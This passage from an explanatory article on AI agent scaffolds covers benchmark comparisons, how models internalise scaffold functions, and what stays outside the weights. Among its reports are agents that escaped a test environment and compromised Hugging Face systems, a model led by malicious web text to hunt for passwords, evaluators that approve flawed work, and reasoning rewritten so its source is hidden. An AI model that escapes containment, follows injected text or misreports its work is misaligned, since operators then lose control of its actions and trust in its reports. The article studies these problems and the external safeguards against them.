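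Scaffolds also differ in how much computation they let a model use. This may explain part of the advantage of Rodionov's more successful agents, but the planning scaffolds on GAIA succeeded with less computation. Time limits can also affect comparisons between scaffolds. In Arjmandi's study, Opus reached the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs with the neutral scaffold and in only one with the native scaffold. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed at that point, so 11 of the 32 unfinished runs still passed. Counting every unfinished run as a failure would have put the native scaffold ahead by almost 6 points. Anthropic found that memory limits can matter too, because on some tasks a tight limit stops an agent while it is installing software, whereas a model that tends to write the mathematics itself can finish.

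Many of the smaller differences may be luck. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* ran the same model in 12 scaffold configurations, with success rates from 50.0% to 66.7%. With 30 tasks per configuration, the best solved only five more than the worst. Liu and Han estimate that even with 45 tasks, a test would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Even a statistically significant difference may not appear in every run. In one of their runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, three scaffolds finished within 0.2 points of each other, but in the next run one of them trailed by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

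## Which scaffold functions do models take over, and which stay outside?

Scaffolding can also lose its value through *internalisation*, which means training a model to do unaided what a scaffold used to make it do. McAteer (2026), in *The Evolution of the Agent Harness*, predicts that models will keep absorbing their scaffolds and engineers will keep deleting the absorbed parts, until the remaining scaffolding mainly serves the people who oversee the agents. Models have already absorbed some functions, but there are good reasons to keep others outside the model.

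### How an imposed step becomes a habit

Internalisation starts when a scaffold makes a model take a useful step it would otherwise skip, such as reopening a saved spreadsheet to check the cells. Developers can train the model to reproduce the resulting runs without the scaffold's instructions. Alternatively, they can keep the scaffold during training and reward the model for success, which makes useful habits more likely. Once the model takes the step without being told to, the scaffold's instruction is redundant. Chunking in Soar similarly turns deliberation into an automatic response, but stores it as a rule that people can read.

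The best-known example of a scaffold function that models took over is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the original version put similar problems with worked solutions in the prompt. A simpler version added a phrase such as "Let's think step by step". With either version, the model wrote out its reasoning and got more arithmetic problems right without further training. Developers later trained models to reason at length before answering. McAteer counts OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, as the first such reasoning model.

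By 2025, asking reasoning models to think step by step did little to improve their answers. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked eight models 198 PhD-level science questions, 25 times under each prompt. Among models without built-in reasoning, asking for step-by-step thinking instead of a direct answer raised the average score of Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13.5 points and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.7. Among reasoning models, it raised o3-mini's score by 2.9 points and o4-mini's by 3.1, but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3. The reasoning models also took 20% to 80% longer to respond.

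Reasoning can still matter even when a prompt to reason step by step adds little. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) compared a step-by-step prompt with two kinds of direct answer. For "requested" answers, they told the model to give only its final answer. For "forced" answers, they wrote the opening of the reply and cut the model off after 16 tokens. With Qwen4-Max's reasoning mode switched off, the step-by-step prompt scored 2.7 points higher than requested answers on competition mathematics and 16.0 points higher than forced ones.

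The reason is that Qwen4-Max wrote long answers to 79% of the questions even when asked for the answer alone. Written reasoning was still worth 16.0 points, but if those long answers already had its full benefit, the prompt to reason could help only with the other 21%. The expected gain would then be 16.0 × 0.21 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the measured 2.7, so the prompt had become nearly redundant. Ariel and colleagues add that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

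### Training a model and then removing its scaffold

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, tried to internalise whole scaffolds. An AI agent first developed a specialised scaffold for each of three kinds of task. The researchers then had GPT-5.6 Sol review every action that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, proposed. GPT-5.6 Sol used the specialised scaffold as private guidance, and rewrote poor actions before they ran. Ye and colleagues trained the small model on the corrected runs and tested it with only a command line. The table shows success rates:

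| Task | Untrained, command line only | Untrained, specialised scaffold | Trained, command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Using several apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Working back from a chemical to its ingredients | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

The trained model beat the specialised scaffold by five spreadsheet tasks out of 100 and six app scenarios out of 56. These margins are small and come from single runs, so a safer conclusion is that training matched the scaffold on both sets of tasks. On chemistry, training recovered only part of the scaffold's gain. The spreadsheet and app scaffolds mostly imposed procedures, such as inspecting a file before editing it, while the chemistry scaffold also supplied knowledge about reactions.

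The small model's results depended heavily on the form of the training runs. On chemistry, training on GPT-5.6 Sol's own runs left the small model at 12%. Training on runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had made inside the specialised scaffold lowered it to 3%, because the small model kept calling tools that were no longer available. Giving the reviewer the correct answers instead of the scaffold's guidance produced only 15%. To be taken over by a model, a scaffold's procedure has to be turned into steps the model can carry out with the tools it will have.

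Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, also put the scaffold back after training to see whether it still helped. Their trained 8-billion-parameter model classified chemical reactions with 90.8% accuracy on its own and 83.6% inside the scaffold. On legal charges and mathematics, reattaching the scaffold changed scores by about a point or less. In one legal case, the scaffold retrieved five precedents for intentional injury, and the model dropped the correct charge, negligent homicide, which it had kept as a possibility when working alone. However, ordinary reinforcement learning without the scaffold reached 90.0% on the chemistry task, so the scaffold accounts for little of the gain there.

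### Procedures that a model is too small to absorb

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, argue that internalisation can fail because combining the answers to simple lookups can be much harder than giving any one of them. For example, a model might be able to say only whether a one-way street leads directly from one junction to another. A scaffold can use that model to find out whether any route exists from the station to the museum, by keeping a list of the junctions it has reached and asking the model about each one in turn.

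Gai and colleagues prove that a network of fixed depth and reasonable size can't do the whole search itself for every map if the length of its chain of thought grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. The proof assumes the widely believed conjecture that NL, a class of problems that includes this one, isn't contained in TC⁰, the class that such networks can compute.

The same limit seemed to appear in practice. Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.6% on competition mathematics with a scaffold that combined many attempts in a tree of 85 model calls. After training on transcripts of these runs, it stalled near 36% in a single pass. A 4-billion-parameter model closed the gap. In a separate arithmetic experiment, longer chains of thought let a small network match and then beat the scaffolded system it was compared with. Ye and colleagues' model may have avoided the limit because its procedures were simpler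 and it still worked over many turns and stored intermediate results in files. The theorem also doesn't cover a large model that reasons at length.

### What Anthropic removed and what it kept

The most detailed account by a developer comes from Anthropic. In March 2026, an engineer there described a scaffold for building whole applications from a one-sentence request. A planner wrote the specification, a generator built the application and an evaluator tested it, with Claude in all three roles. When the engineer first tried to simplify the scaffold, they removed too much at once and performance fell, so they then removed one part at a time. The account rests on judgements about a few long runs, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

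Decomposition was the function the model most clearly took over. With Claude Opus 4.5, the generator built one feature at a time in "sprints". Before each sprint, it agreed with the evaluator on what would count as finished. With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours.

The planner stayed because, without it, Opus 4.6 started building without writing a specification and produced an application with fewer features. The planner was also Claude, so the model could evidently plan, but it didn't plan enough unless the scaffold made it. The planner left most technical details to the generator because an error in a detailed plan would have spread to everything built on it.

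Self-critique was weaker still. Agents that graded their own work tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre. A separate evaluator was also lenient, and sometimes found a real problem but approved the work anyway. Still, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator checked the work at the end instead of after every sprint. This check was unnecessary on easier work, but in the music program it caught a record button that switched on and off without recording anything.

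Models have taken over only part of memory management. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish prematurely as it approached what it took to be the limit of its prompt, so the scaffold cleared the prompt and passed a handover note to a fresh agent. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing this, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* says the resets became "dead weight". Software still summarised the history when it grew too long. Models have also become better at choosing what to write down. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* describes Claude playing a Pokémon game, where early notes recorded facts such as which creature was a caterpillar. Opus 4.6 kept ten files in folders, including one of lessons from its own failures. The model now decided what to remember, but its notes were still stored in files outside it.

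There is less evidence about delegation. Anthropic at first gave Claude a single isolated computing environment because earlier models couldn't handle several. Newer models can choose which of many environments to send work to, but delegation also involves dividing a job among agents and judging what they return. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding scaffolds, reports that Claude Code lets agents start sub-agents that can start their own, while Aider has no sub-agents. Even when a model decides whom to delegate to, software has to start the other agents and carry the messages.

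The Anthropic engineer concludes that the range of useful scaffolds "moves" rather than shrinks as models improve, because better models can attempt harder work that needs new support.

### What cannot move into the weights, or should not

Zhao and colleagues propose that training can absorb a scaffold's contribution if the model could reproduce it from the task and its weights alone. Planning before solving meets this test. Comparing a legal case with retrieved precedents meets it in part, because the model can learn to make comparisons but not the contents of a changing library. Live search, running code and working in an environment that keeps its own state do not meet it. However, some functions stay outside the model for practical reasons, not because training could never absorb them.

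Records that must outlast a session have to be stored outside the model, because its weights normally don't change as the agent works. Retraining after each session would be slow and wouldn't guarantee an exact record that someone could consult or delete. Anthropic keeps a log of every event outside the prompt and the control code. If the control code crashes, a new copy reads the log and resumes from the last event. The agent can also use the log to recover details that a summary left out.

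A model's weights can't contain facts newer than its training, and more reasoning won't reveal today's price or which room now holds the key. Anthropic's application builder had a milder version of this problem. Claude's training data contained so little about building agents, a recent practice, that the engineer had to add instructions on it.

Models could take over some exact computation, since they can do long multiplication in writing. But they can make an error at each digit, while a program gives the same correct answer every time with very little computation. A model can usefully learn when to run the program. Ye and colleagues found 60 chemistry tasks in which the untrained model checked its answer with RDKit, a chemistry program, only when it had the specialised scaffold. The trained model ran the check in all 60 without that scaffold.

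An independent check, such as a test suite or a proof checker, has to stay outside the agent's weights because it would no longer be independent if it were part of them.

Permissions have to be enforced outside the model, because training can only make a forbidden action less likely. Malicious text on a web page might lead a model to search its own environment for passwords. Anthropic therefore stores access credentials where the code that Claude writes can't reach them, and a separate program uses them on Claude's behalf. Anthropic considered giving Claude credentials with limited powers to be a weaker protection, because it relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with them.

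This function becomes more important as models become more capable. *Agent harness engineering* (Shaket, 2026) cites a July incident in which a frontier laboratory's agents escaped their test environment, reached the internet and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Barbaste and colleagues compared eight scaffolds in April and July 2026 and found that rules about behaviour were moving from prompts into configuration, where software can apply them regardless of what the model writes. Even mini-SWE-agent, the smallest scaffold they studied at about 100 lines of code, limits the number of steps and the cost.

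### Which parts of a self-written scaffold helped

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) tested the parts of a scaffold separately. In its system, AHE, one agent attempts tasks, another analyses the failures and a third edits the scaffold, all using GPT-5.4. For every edit, the third agent records the failures that prompted it, their likely cause and the tasks the edit should fix or might break. The next round tests these predictions, and AHE undoes edits that don't work.

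AHE began with a single command-line tool. After ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, success on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 had risen from 69.7% to 77.0%. Lin and colleagues then added each part of the finished scaffold to the original one by itself:

| Part added | What it contained | Success | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | 12 lessons about awkward cases | 75.3% | +5.6 |
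| Tools | a command line that also shows hints from nearby files | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware (code that runs between the model's turns) | a forced check before finishing | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The differences are too small to establish that models have already absorbed general advice and now benefit only from specific facts and working code, though they fit that idea. Each of the four percentages matches a whole number of tasks, as it would if the agent had tried each task once. If so, the agent solved five more tasks with memory, three more with tools and two more with middleware, but two fewer with the prompt. Liu and Han's exact repeats suggest that differences of two or three tasks could easily be luck. The prompt was also tested without the other parts, which some of its rules relied on.

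The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 from the whole scaffold. Lin and colleagues explain that several parts required similar final checks, so the full scaffold wasted turns repeating them. On the hardest tasks, memory alone reached 63.3% and the full scaffold only 53.3%.

They also gave the finished scaffold, unchanged, to models from three other families. Compared with the original command line, it added 10.1 points for a DeepSeek model, 6.3 for a Qwen model and 5.1 for a Gemini model. The scaffold had also helped GPT-5.4, so its benefit doesn't depend on traits specific to one developer's models.

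But the other models ran the same 89 tasks on which AHE had developed the scaffold, so some of its lessons may be specific to those tasks. On 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold raised GPT-5.4's success rate only from 75.2% to 75.6%, or two tasks, though with 12% fewer tokens. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the transferred scaffold with a good existing one on the other models. They also didn't test its parts separately on those models, so the results can't show whether memory is the most useful part for every model family. The results also don't establish that weaker models gain more, because the Gemini model started with the lowest score and gained the least of the three.

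### When models write the scaffold

AHE suggests another possible future, in which explicit structure persists but people no longer write it. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes several systems that write or optimise scaffolds automatically. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) keeps the model and its tools fixed and updates only the scaffold's code. It uses one set of tasks to decide which versions to accept and another for the final test, which avoids the overlap in AHE's main result.

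Even with AHE, people still set the test and the permissions, and the agent being tested cannot change them. Lin and colleagues did not let AHE edit the program that scores the tasks, switch to another model or raise the amount of reasoning. Any of these changes could have improved the score without improving the scaffold.

A scaffold written by a model can still be easy to inspect. AHE stores the scaffold's parts as separate files and records the reason for each edit, so a person can read a change and undo it. But the stated reasons are a poor guide to side effects, since AHE's editing agent predicted about half of the tasks its edits fixed and only 11% of those they broke. The code also grows quickly, and AHE's command-line tool alone reached 1,364 lines. *Harness Handbook* (2026) aims to make scaffolds that keep changing easier to read and edit, and notes that most research has focused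 on building scaffolds rather than understanding existing ones.

Internalisation makes inspection harder, because an operator can't open a file to find or delete a rule. The operator may also be unable to tell from the model's reasoning where a procedure came from. In *EvoIn* (2026), an agent develops a scaffold and then rewrites the training runs so that references to the scaffold's instructions become the model's own reasoning. Zhao and colleagues' legal model shows that such reasoning can be misleading. Inside the scaffold, the model compared each case with precedents that an operator could look up. After training, it cited a past case in 39 of 40 sampled answers, without the scaffold or any retrieved cases.
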